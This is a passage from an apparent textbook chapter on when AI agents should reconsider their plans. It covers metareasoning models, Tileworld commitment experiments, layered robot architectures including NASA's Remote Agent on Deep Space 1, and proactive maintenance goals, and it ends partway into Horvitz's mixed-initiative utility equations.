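These assumptions can make an agent stop thinking too early. Suppose the courier's default route takes 15 minutes. A shortcut takes 6 minutes if a certain door is open and a certain lift is working, but 25 minutes otherwise, because the robot has to turn back. The door is open half the time, the lift works half the time, and the robot needs half a minute to work out the state of either one from its stored reports. If it learns only that the door is open, or only that the lift is working, the shortcut still takes 15.5 minutes on average, so the robot keeps to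 the default. Neither computation alone could change the robot's action, so under the rule it does neither. But a robot that worked out the state of the door, and then of the lift if the door was open, would save nine minutes one time in four. It would save 2.25 minutes on average, after an average of 45 seconds of thought.

Subtracting a single time cost also assumes that delay makes every action worse by the same amount. This fails if staff are about to shut the fire door on the main route, because the robot could lose that route by thinking for a minute, while the detour would remain as good as before.

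### How often to review a plan

Russell and Wefald's rule applies to a single decision. A designer may also want to know how often an agent should review its plan when nothing has prompted it to. The following simplified model illustrates that question.

An agent carries out a plan step by step and reviews it every T steps. At each step, something makes the plan useless with probability λ, and the agent cannot tell until its next review. Each review means planning again, which uses c units of resources, and each step taken on a useless plan wastes w units.

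If λT is small, the plan fails during an interval with a probability of about λT. On average the failure comes halfway through, so the agent wastes about T/2 steps before its next review. The expected waste per interval is therefore λT × wT/2. Adding the cost of the review and dividing by T gives the average cost per step:

c/T + λwT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives a best interval of

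T\* = √(2c/(λw)).

With c = w = 1 and λ = 0.005, the best interval between reviews is √400 = 20 steps, at an average cost of 0.1 per step. If λ rises to 0.02, the best interval is 10 steps and the average cost is 0.2 per step. The agent should therefore review its plan only twice as often when the world becomes four times as changeable. If the cost of planning quadruples instead, the agent should wait twice as long between reviews.

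The agent doesn't need to get the review interval exactly right. With λ = 0.005, reviewing every 10 steps or every 40 steps costs 0.125 per step, 25 per cent more than the minimum. But reviewing after every step costs about 1.0, ten times the minimum.

The formula holds only when failures are rare within an interval, as in the two cases above, where the expected number per interval is 0.1 and 0.2. If c = 100 and λ = 0.02, the formula gives an interval of 100 steps, all of them wasted, which cannot be right. In this case the agent should not schedule reviews at all, because a new plan lasts about 50 steps on average, so a review saves at most about 50 steps, which is less than c.

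The model also assumes that the agent can't notice a failure between reviews. If it could notice failures immediately and at no cost, it would replan only after a failure, at an average cost of λc per step. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, this is 0.005, a twentieth of the cost of the best fixed schedule, so nearly all of that schedule's cost comes from not knowing whether the plan still works.

### Tileworld

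*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing strategies for dividing time between reasoning and acting. An agent moves around a grid, delivers tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there, or a better one may open nearby. The experimenter can vary the environment and the agent's strategy. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

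Several later experiments used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. The agent always knows where every hole is, without using any time or resources to find out, and plans a route to one hole at a time. Researchers report its *effectiveness*, its score divided by the most it could in principle have scored.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used the simpler version to compare bold agents, which finish each plan before making another, with more cautious ones. The bold agents did better when planning was slow. When planning was fast and the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did as well as the bold ones.

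This agrees with the review model. Slow planning raises c, which lengthens the best interval between reviews, while fast planning and rapid change shorten it. With w = 1, c = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the best interval is one step, which is how often the cautious agent reviews its plan.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned when its target hole vanished. In the test they reported, it outperformed the more cautious agents. A vanished target is a good reason to deliberate, because the old plan can no longer score and deliberating will almost certainly change what the agent does. The agent also saved time by not reviewing plans that were still sound. Its behaviour resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment.

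### Commitment at different rates of change

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison with the compatibility filter she had designed with Bratman and Israel. She thought the original Tileworld gave an agent too little to deliberate about, because filling holes was its only kind of goal and every way of filling a hole earned the same score. In her extended version, the agent also had a maintenance goal, which was to keep its fuel tank from running empty. It could build stockpiles of tiles at particular places. Tiles and holes had shapes, and the agent scored more if they matched. It could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned fuel faster.

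Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

Agents with more commitment tended to be more effective, but effectiveness levelled off at both the high and low ends of the commitment scale. The table compares the most and least committed agents. The *t* value is the difference between their average scores divided by an estimate of the random error in that difference, so a high value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

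| Rate of change | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1.12 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 4.13 | 5.73 | 6.69 | 7.00 | 4.91 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 0.71 |

The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied so much between trials that the difference could have been due to chance. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so there was little room for a difference. The benefit rose to a peak at middling rates and then fell, though Pollack described the difference between the two agents as "not enormous".

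She attributed the peak to two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. When the world changes slowly, the agent has few new options and usually enough time to consider them. As changes become more frequent, it has more options and less time to respond, so it benefits more from ignoring most of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so ignoring a good option does more harm. Past the peak, this harm grows faster than the benefit.

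This explanation fits the curve, but Pollack did not measure the two effects separately. She also varied only commitment and the rate of change, not the speed of deliberation. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents caught up when planning was fast, and Pollack's least committed agent might have too if it had deliberated faster.

### An agent that sets its own commitment

In all these experiments the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), used Russell and Wefald's approach to build an agent that makes this choice itself while running. They tested it in the simpler Tileworld, on a 20-by-20 grid. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 units of world time, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 units. They varied dynamism, the number of units that pass for each step the agent takes, from 1 to 80. At the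 fastest setting, a hole lasted seven or eight steps on average, and a new one appeared about every two steps.

Before each step, the adaptive agent compares the distance to its target with a rough estimate of how far it would have to go if it chose again. It keeps to its plan if

distance to target < average distance ÷ expected new holes,

and deliberates otherwise. The average distance is the distance from the agent to a square on the grid, averaged over all the squares. Expected new holes is the number that should have appeared since the agent last deliberated, given how fast the world changes.

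Suppose the agent has just chosen a hole 12 steps away, and the average distance stays at 10. The table shows the result of applying the rule in three cases. In the last case, the count of new holes begins when the agent starts planning, so it includes holes that appear during the four steps that planning takes.

| Case | Steps taken on the plan | Expected new holes | Average distance ÷ new holes | Distance left | Decision |
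|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hole every 10 steps, free planning | 6 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 6 | Keep going |
| New hole every 2 steps, free planning | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 11 | Keep going |
| New hole every 2 steps, free planning | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Deliberate |
| New hole every 2 steps, planning takes 4 steps | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 11 | Deliberate |

In the slowly changing world, the agent goes all the way to its target without reconsidering. In the faster-changing world, it reconsiders after two steps, or after one if planning is slow. It also becomes harder to distract as it gets closer to the target. If the target in the last case had been only three steps away, the agent would have gone there without reconsidering.

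The estimate is crude. On a flat grid, the distance to the nearest of several randomly placed holes is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so four new holes would put the nearest one at about half the average distance. The rule uses a quarter instead, which makes the agent reconsider too readily when many holes have appeared.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this agent with a bold one and a cautious one, using 25 trials and planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every level of dynamism. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious one did better above that. Planning time therefore cannot explain the cautious agent's disadvantage at lower dynamism. It may have lost steps by turning towards new holes before reaching old ones, though Schut and Wooldridge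 did not test this.

As planning slowed, the adaptive agent lost most of its advantage over the bold one. When planning took four steps, the two were about equally effective, and the cautious agent was affected most because it planned again after every step. Schut and Wooldridge still preferred the adaptive agent because it was as effective as the bold one with far fewer moves. This matters mainly if movement drains a battery or wears out a motor, and the agent may have moved less partly because it spent more time standing still and planning.

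Schut and Wooldridge also gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appeared, which the other two agents did not use. This rate stayed the same throughout each run. In a hospital where corridors close more often on weekdays, an agent with a fixed closure rate would reconsider too rarely at some times and too often at others. Schut and Wooldridge planned to have later versions learn the rate from experience, and researchers have since trained language-model agents to decide when to plan.

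### Why slow planning seems to favour both kinds of agent

Kinny and Georgeff found that slow planning favours bold agents, which stay committed to their plans. An agent that chooses well when to reconsider should therefore become bolder as planning gets slower, but Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent became less committed to its plans.

Schut and Wooldridge explained that the longer planning takes, the more can happen in the meantime, and so the more attractive it becomes to plan again soon. This is partly right, because a plan that took four steps to make suits the world as it was four steps ago, and the agent achieves at best what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. But planning again would take another four steps, and the new plan would be just as old when it was ready.

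Schut and Wooldridge's general theory subtracts the time that deliberation takes, as Russell and Wefald's does, but their published rule for Tileworld leaves this time out and only compares two distances. Slow planning affects the rule only by increasing the expected number of new holes, which always pushes the agent towards deliberating.

Suppose the target is seven steps away, the rule's estimate of the distance to a new hole is four steps, and planning takes four steps. Under the printed rule, the agent should deliberate because seven is more than four, but it would spend four steps planning to save three. Russell and Wefald's rule gives deliberation a net value of 3 − 4 = −1, so the agent should keep going.

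The two findings are therefore compatible. The bold agent did well in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment because it rarely had to wait for the planner, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's agent responded to the extra changes but did not count the time spent waiting. Its lower commitment was a result of this particular rule, not evidence that agents should reconsider more often when planning is slow. The adaptive agent's shrinking lead suggests the opposite. Schut and Wooldridge did not run a version of the rule that subtracted planning time, which would have tested this directly.

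### Comparison with near-optimal policies

Experiments that compare strategies can't show how far the best one is from ideal behaviour. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure this gap by treating Tileworld as a Markov decision process. An agent that follows an optimal policy for such a process has no plan to reconsider. If its target vanishes, it looks up the action for the new state.

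The table is too large to compute for most grids. On an n × n grid, the agent can be in any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states, a 5 × 5 grid has 839 million, and a 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons judged direct calculation feasible only up to 4 × 4, or perhaps 5 × 5.

For larger grids they approximated the optimal policy in two ways. In one, the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. In the other, they covered a 7 × 7 area around the agent with four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, looked up the best action in each, and chose the one with the highest expected value. They compared these policies with an adaptive belief-desire-intention agent that Schut had written, using 20 runs at each rate of change.

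On a 7 × 7 grid, the policy that considered the nearest three holes seemed to be the best of the approximations. It outperformed Schut's agent even when that agent could plan instantly. This shows that Schut's agent was not close to optimal there, since the optimum must be at least as good as any approximation to it. A better rule for reconsidering might not be enough to make up the difference, because an agent that plans a route to one hole at a time ignores what it will do afterwards, while a policy can favour a hole because others are close to it.

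On a 20 × 20 grid the order was reversed. Schut's agent, with a planning time of two steps, did far better than the approximate policies when the world changed slowly, though its lead almost disappeared in very fast worlds. The agent following the moving-window policy could see only three squares in each direction, while Schut's agent could see the whole grid. The result shows that a simple planner that sees everything can beat a sophisticated policy that ignores most of the grid. Nobody could compute the optimum for the larger grid, so there is little evidence of how close Schut's agent came to it.

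Simari and Parsons called their work preliminary and their approximations "somewhat crude". The main lesson for a designer is that an agent may not need a rule for reconsidering if its whole task is small enough to fit into a table that a computer can calculate in advance, though the hospital courier's task is much too large for that.

### When noticing a change is neither free nor certain

In the simpler Tileworld, an agent knows immediately and for certain when a hole has vanished. Kinny and Georgeff's most successful agent depended on this, because it planned again when its target disappeared. The courier would not find out that the laboratory had closed its hatch until it arrived or someone sent it a message. It could go and look, or radio the laboratory every few minutes, but this would take effort that the Tileworld agent doesn't need to make, and the courier would again need something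 like the review model to decide how often to ask.

Sensors can also be wrong. Suppose that on 1 per cent of steps, the courier's sensors falsely report that its route is blocked. A 20-step plan then has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and each one makes the robot replan unnecessarily. The robot could wait for several readings to agree, but it would then respond more slowly to real blockages. Schut and Wooldridge had earlier varied how much of the grid their agents could see, which tests the effect of missing information rather than false information.

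Parsons and colleagues included noisy sensors in the simulated run in which the crisp-fetching robot Milou found a closed door and went to the other room first. Milou's navigation system sends the deliberating part of the program two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how far the robot has achieved its current intention. The other measures how adequate its current route is, taking into account how hard the route is, whether its preconditions hold, and whether the robot's low-level behaviours conflict. The system updates both numbers ten times a second, and a rise in the first or a fall in the second can make the robot reconsider.

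About 20 seconds into the run, Milou reached the closed door and the adequacy of its route fell to 0. The navigation system found another route through a cluttered corridor, but this raised the adequacy to only 0.2. At about 30 seconds, the robot reconsidered and set off for the other room. Parsons and colleagues had delayed the signal so that the navigation system could try to solve a problem before the robot reconsidered its goal. If the system had found a good second route, the robot would not have needed to deliberate.

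At about 160 seconds, Milou returned to the first room and found the door still shut. Adequacy again fell sharply and the robot reconsidered, but it had no other room left to visit, so it kept its intention and took the difficult corridor. By Parsons and colleagues' standard, this deliberation was wasted because it changed nothing. The robot could tell from the drop in adequacy that its intention had become hard to achieve, but not whether it had anything better to do.

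Parsons and colleagues presented the run as a feasibility study and did not compare it with other ways of triggering deliberation. They also pointed out that the deliberating part of the program received no direct information about the surroundings. If someone had opened a door that offered Milou a shortcut, nothing would have prompted the robot to reconsider, because its current route would have remained as adequate as before.

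## Layered architectures that plan and react at once

The Tileworld agents stood still while they planned, so they had to weigh the benefit of planning against the steps they could have taken in that time. A layered agent runs a slow planner and a fast controller as separate processes, so it can keep avoiding obstacles while it plans a route. The designer must then decide what the agent does when the layers output conflicting actions.

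### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

The best-known layered architecture has three layers. The earliest description Gat found is in James Firby's 1989 thesis, and he recalls that at least three groups arrived at similar designs at about the same time. The groups wanted robots that could switch tasks. A small robot called Tooth, finished in 1989, could reliably find foam coffee cups and carry them to a light, but it couldn't do anything else unless someone rewrote its program.

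In Gat's terms, the layers are:

- **The controller**, a set of feedback loops that connect sensors directly to motors. Each loop produces a simple behaviour, such as following a wall.
- **The sequencer**, which chooses the behaviour the controller runs at each moment and decides what to do when one fails.
- **The deliberator**, which does the slow work, such as planning a route.

Gat sorted programs into these layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. He did this because anything an agent stores can stop matching the world, as a plan can. But having no memory also causes problems. When a sonar pulse glances off a smooth wall and never returns, the wall seems to vanish, and the robot should remember that it was there a moment ago. Gat allowed the controller to keep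 such memories for a short fixed time, which limits how long a mistake can last.

The layers also differ in speed. The controller must finish each cycle within a short, fixed time. The sequencer must avoid any computation that is slow compared with changes in the environment, which usually rules out searching through possible futures. The deliberator has no time limit, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before it produces an answer. The planner could run in the controller if the world changed slowly enough or the planner were fast enough, but Gat thought nobody could build one that fast for realistic environments.

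Suppose the hospital courier's controller adjusts the wheels 20 times a second and its deliberator needs 30 seconds to plan a route. At 10:03 the robot reaches the shut fire door. The controller stops it within a twentieth of a second and signals that it can't go forward. The sequencer tries a standard remedy, such as radioing a porter. If nobody answers, it calls the deliberator to plan another route and meanwhile has the controller back the robot out of people's way.

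This depends on the controller detecting its own failures. Gat argued that designers cannot build behaviours that never fail on a real robot, but can try to build ones that detect every failure. Firby's sequencer stored several methods for each task in what he called a reactive action package, and when it received a report that one method had failed, it tried another.

Gat's main example is Alfred, a robot about a foot across that entered a contest in 1993. In one event it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It was given a map but not its starting position. The controller followed the walls, and the sequencer recorded each turn. The deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one location fitted, then planned a path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it could not detect coffeepots and people had to tell it when it was near one. One person wrote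 all the contest-specific code in three days. That is good evidence that the design makes a robot easy to program, but the contest doesn't show how much of the result was due to the architecture rather than the programmer's skill.

The boundaries between Alfred's layers were not strict. Responding to a collision required some memory, so Gat would ideally have put it in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions by the strain on its motors, and it had to back away quickly to relieve the strain, so Gat put the response in the controller.

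### Commands and advice

Designers disagreed about which layer should control the others. In 3T, an architecture built on Firby's packages, the planner sends plans to the sequencer, which carries them out. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the deliberator and queries it as needed. Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, adds that the sequencer can stop a deliberation it has started.

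The choice affects which layer decides when to reconsider. In an ATLANTIS-style courier, the sequencer decides when to request a new route. It can respond sensibly to a blocked corridor, but if it does no searching, it may miss a much better route made possible by a repaired lift. A planner in charge could find that route if it had information about the repair. Gat pointed out that the two arrangements can be combined. The ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan, and Firby's packages can call planning programs for particular answers.

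In Brooks's subsumption architecture, a higher layer takes over by replacing a lower layer's signals. Tooth's higher layers instead gave the lower ones input or advice. Alfred's steering worked in much the same way. If there was an obstacle on one side only, the controller turned away from it, and otherwise it could follow a heading from the sequencer. The higher layer could therefore set Alfred's course without needing information about every obstacle on the way.

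### Letting every layer propose an action

Ferguson (1992), in *TouringMachines*, gave no layer general authority over the others. His agents moved around a simulated world of paths, junctions and traffic lights, and had three layers that ran at the same time:

- The reactive layer responded to immediate dangers, such as an obstacle that suddenly appeared.
- The planning layer worked out how to reach a destination on time, and left details open until the agent needed them.
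- The modelling layer built models of other agents, and of the agent itself, to predict when their goals would conflict.

All three layers received information from the sensors at the start of each short time step, and each could send commands to the motors by the end of it. Each layer handled only part of the agent's job, so Ferguson thought their commands would inevitably conflict at times. He added control rules, called censors and suppressors, that in particular situations could change what a layer received from the sensors or what it sent to the motors.

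Suppose the courier robot has to hand a sample to a porter waiting by the lift. The planning layer issues a command to drive up to him, but the reactive layer detects an obstacle two metres ahead and issues a command to swerve. A control rule could resolve the conflict by removing the porter from the reactive layer's input during a handover. The reactive layer would then no longer make the robot swerve around him, but it would still detect a visitor who walked between the robot and the porter.

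But if the porter stepped forward suddenly, the reactive layer would not detect him either. A safer rule would act on the layer's output, deleting its commands to swerve around the porter but keeping its commands to brake. The designer has to anticipate such cases, and there can be many. If each of three layers can output any of ten actions, there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations.

### Passing control up and down

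Müller's own architecture, InteRRaP, reduces the number of message combinations by having each of its three layers exchange messages only with its neighbours. If each layer has ten possible messages, the two pairs of neighbours have 2 × 10² = 200 combinations. The lowest layer contains ready-made behaviours, the middle one plans for the agent alone, and the top one makes plans with other agents. Control starts at the bottom. A layer that cannot handle a situation passes it up, and the layer that finds a solution passes the solution down for execution.

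Suppose the courier is carrying a sample due at 10:30, and at 10:04 it meets another delivery robot in a corridor too narrow for them to pass.

1. The behaviour layer stops the courier and looks for a gap. It finds none and passes the problem up.
2. The local planning layer looks for another route. The only one takes 30 minutes, so the sample would arrive at 10:34. It passes the problem up again.
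3. The cooperative planning layer contacts the other robot, which has no urgent delivery. They agree that the other robot will back into a side room.
4. The cooperative layer passes this agreement down. The local planning layer turns it into two steps, waiting and then driving on, and the behaviour layer carries them out.

The top layer is activated only when the courier needs it, so the robot does not negotiate with everyone it meets. The disadvantage is that the layer may be activated late. A TouringMachine's modelling layer could have detected the other robot and predicted the conflict before either robot entered the corridor.

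InteRRaP also relies on a layer detecting when it cannot handle a situation. In a crowded corridor, the courier's behaviour layer might dodge one person after another for 20 minutes. It would not pass control to the layer above, because it had handled each person correctly, but the sample would be late. To prevent this, the designer has to make some part of the agent check its progress towards the laboratory as well as its success in avoiding people.

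### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave a layered AI system control of a working spacecraft. Controllers usually sent Deep Space 1 detailed lists of timed commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how the system, called Remote Agent, instead received goals and worked out the commands itself. It had three main components:

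- **The planner** turned goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine, into a plan with flexible timing.
- **The executive** broke each activity in the plan into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software, and checked the results.
- **Livingstone**, the fault-diagnosis program, followed the executive's commands and compared the sensor readings with a model of the hardware. If they did not match, it worked out what had probably failed and suggested a remedy.

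*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to make a plan of 15 to 25 activities, using about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor. The other two components therefore had to deal with anything urgent. NASA JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes how the system escalated problems. The executive first requested a quick fix from Livingstone, such as turning a camera off and on again. If that failed, it requested a new plan from the planner, and if the problem was too serious, the system waited for help from Earth. While the planner worked on a replacement plan, the executive kept the spacecraft idle in a safe state.

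The team could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so it fed Remote Agent false readings that imitated three faults.

| Simulated fault | Intended response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch sticks on | Try repeatedly to turn it off, then abandon the plan and make a new one that leaves the camera on |
| A device stops communicating over the spacecraft's data bus | Reset the device's connection and continue the plan |
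| A thruster valve sticks shut | Infer from the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves has stuck, and switch to a control mode that works whichever one it is |

Only the first fault required a new plan. In the third, Livingstone did not need to identify which of the two valves was faulty, because the same remedy worked for either.

The team originally prepared a six-day run. Two months before the experiment, the mission's managers asked the team not to switch the camera off and to run the engine for only about 12 hours, so the team compressed the run into two days. It began at 11:04 on Monday 17 May, Pacific time. The team soon became worried because the planner was searching for a plan differently than it had in the ground tests. The file of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, but it still produced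 a correct plan. Remote Agent then dealt with the stuck camera switch, made a new plan, took its navigation pictures and started the engine.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although Remote Agent was still running and the spacecraft was in no danger. The team sent the executive simple commands to collect information, and then ended the run. By then Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

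### The deadlock and the recovery

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor, and two of them were each waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this happened:

1. The first thread checked a counter to see whether any new event had occurred. None had, so it decided to sleep until the next one.
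2. Before it fell asleep, the second thread signalled an event. The first thread was not yet waiting for a signal, so it missed this one.
3. The first thread went to sleep.
4. The second thread waited for a signal that the first thread would have sent if it had been awake.

The programmers should have put both the check and the start of the wait inside a critical section, which prevents other threads from running between the two. Without it, the program failed only if the second thread sent its signal in that brief gap, which had not happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

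The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur in a short run. Working overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour run in about ten hours to cover the remaining objectives. They also prepared a procedure to follow if the deadlock happened again.

The second run started on Friday morning and went well until Remote Agent tried to start the engine. A message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues noted that the flight software could have prevented the problem by resending its readings at regular intervals.

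### Faults between working parts

The deadlock left the engine running because the program responsible for stopping it was suspended. Remote Agent had not decided to continue its plan, although from outside it appeared to be persisting too long. Livingstone could not diagnose the problem because it had models of switches, valves and other hardware, but not of the executive's threads. Both threads behaved normally when the timing was right. The lost message disrupted the second run even though the engine and Remote Agent were both working.

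The planner had shown a similar weakness before the flight. Its tests covered every pair of settings, but some failures depended on three at once: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next period for taking pictures began, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn. Shortening the run from six days to two made such failures more likely because it removed the spare time between activities. The team redesigned the two-day run to avoid the harmful combinations, then tested the planner at and around 25 points in time when a new plan would have a different structure. The team estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, and prepared a backup procedure.

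Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had concentrated too much on testing the models of the spacecraft, and had tested the programs that used those models, and the connections between them, mainly as a side effect. The deadlock did not appear in over 300 hours of tests on the complete system, so more testing of the same kind might not have revealed it.

A model checker, a program that works through every order in which threads can take their turns, could have found the deadlock. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used one on another part of the executive and found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. The code that failed in flight was written after this check, and nobody repeated the check. When the deadlock occurred, the group tried to find it without being told where it was. Half of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines, the other half built a simplified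 model of those lines, and by Sunday the checker had found the deadlock. Some members recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped.

Remote Agent met all its objectives, which were to demonstrate particular abilities, such as making a new plan after a failure. The demonstrations showed that a layered agent could run a spacecraft and recover from faults its designers had prepared for, but two short runs are not enough to estimate how often it would have failed over a whole mission.

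### Pairing a reasoning model with an action model

Recent robots divide the work in a similar way, but use neural networks for both planning and movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, is a vision-language-action model, like π0.5. It works with a second model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which breaks a long task into steps, looks up information when necessary, and gives the action model a plain-language instruction for each step. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can also use images to check whether a step has succeeded, so it does some of the work of Gat's sequencer as well as his deliberator.

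The two levels can communicate in numbers instead of words. In Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in the same year, a vision-language model updates its interpretation of the scene seven to nine times a second and passes it on as a list of numbers. A smaller network uses these numbers and the latest images to control the robot 200 times a second. At eight updates a second, the smaller network issues 25 commands for each update it receives, so it can correct a slipping grip without waiting for the larger model.

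When the planner's instructions are in words, a person can read them, which makes it easier to find out which model made a mistake. But "put the cup on the shelf" leaves out how full the cup is, so the action model has to detect that itself. A list of numbers can include such details but is hard for people to read. In either case, the slow model's message may be out of date by the time the fast model acts on it, as Remote Agent's record of the engine was.

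### Does layering only move the problem?

A critic could say that layers do not resolve the conflict between persistence and responsiveness, because someone still has to decide which layer takes control. A fixed order of priority does not work well. Gat quotes a 1991 criticism of Brooks's architecture by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who found that a low layer sometimes needs to override a higher one. The courier robot's reactive layer should take control when a child runs in front of it, but its planning layer should take control when it has to approach a porter. A rule that distinguishes these cases has to depend on the robot's goals as well as its surroundings, and layering was supposed to make that judgement easier.

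Layering does remove one part of the conflict, because planning no longer delays the robot's response to anything the reactive layer can handle alone. As Müller notes, a reactive layer can watch for emergencies while another layer plans. Suppose the courier robot moves at one metre a second and takes 30 seconds to plan. With only one process, it would have to stop or travel 30 metres without checking its surroundings. With a reactive controller that runs 20 times a second, it can keep moving while it plans and travels only five centimetres between checks.

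The designer can also settle some conflicts in advance with a simple rule. Deep Space 1 had its own fault protection, which could respond to the same faults as Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues made Remote Agent slightly more sensitive so that it would act first. If Remote Agent did not fix a fault quickly enough, the fault protection would shut it down and take over.

Someone still had to choose that limit. If it was too short, the fault protection would interrupt repairs that were about to succeed, and if it was too long, a real fault would have more time to do damage. Layering also does little to resolve conflicts between two goals that both require planning. When Ward 6 calls with an urgent sample, the controller can keep the courier robot from hitting anyone, but it can't determine whether the robot should turn round.

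## Acting before a change occurs or before anyone asks

So far, the courier robot has mostly responded to things that had already happened, such as a shut door or a call from a ward. An agent can also act on a prediction. The robot can predict fairly easily when its battery will run low. An assistant that offers help unasked has to predict what a person wants, and the person may object even if the prediction is right.

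### Keeping the battery charged

Suppose the courier has a maintenance goal of keeping its charge at 20 per cent or more. At 10:00 it has 35 per cent and is two minutes from its dock when Ward 6 requests a delivery, due at the laboratory by 10:45. The job takes 20 minutes, and driving uses one percentage point a minute.

With a *reactive* maintenance goal, the robot acts only after the condition has failed. It sets off immediately, and just after 10:15 its charge drops below 20 per cent with the sample on board. It drives ten minutes to the dock, charges to 84 per cent at three points a minute, and reaches the laboratory at about 11:00.

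With a *proactive* maintenance goal, the robot acts when it predicts that the condition will fail. Before setting off, it calculates that it would finish the job with 15 per cent charge left, so it first charges at the dock for 17 minutes, then delivers the sample at 10:41. If the sample had been due at 10:30, the robot could have declined the job at 10:00, while the ward still had time to send a porter.

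Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, gave agents a lookahead mechanism for this purpose. Two of the definitions in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* come from that work and from a later article, *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014). A maintenance goal M(x, m, s, f) belongs to an agent x that wants to keep a condition m true. The goal has a success condition s and a failure condition f, and the agent can process it as follows:

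1. If s or f holds, end the goal.
2. If the agent believes that m is false, adopt the goal of making it true again.
3. If the agent believes that m is true, but the lookahead mechanism predicts that m will become false unless the agent acts, adopt the goal of preventing this.
4. Otherwise, carry on and check again later.

A reactive maintenance goal leaves out step 3. A proactive one still needs step 2, because the prediction may miss something. The algorithm specifies how to use a prediction, but the designer supplies the lookahead mechanism that makes it.

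The courier's lookahead mechanism could add up the energy that each step of its plan uses, but it would have to include every job the robot has accepted. If the robot had 35 per cent charge, two deliveries that use 12 points each would pass the check separately, but together they would leave it with 11 per cent. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied how an agent should choose which intention to work on when it also has conditions to maintain, in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*.

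If the courier robot underestimates the energy a job needs, it runs low on the way and falls back on the reactive rule. If it overestimates, it recharges too early or declines a job it could have done. Recharging early wastes less time than it seems to because the robot would have had to charge later anyway, but it loses any job it declines.

The robot should therefore consider how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. In the example, recharging first delays the delivery by 21 minutes, while running low on the way delays it by about 40. If only the average delay mattered, the robot should recharge first when the chance of running low is above 21/40, or about 53 per cent. With a deadline of 10:45, it should recharge first even if the chance is small, because it would then arrive at 10:41, whereas running low on the way would delay it until about 11:00.

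### When to help a person unasked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to help that nobody has requested. His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

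The expected utility of helping depends on which goals the user might have. Horvitz considered the simplest case, in which the user either has a goal G or doesn't. Let p be the probability of G given the evidence, A acting and ¬A not acting. Then

EU(A) = p u(A, G) + (1 − p) u(A, ¬G)

EU(¬A) = p u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) u(¬A, ¬G).

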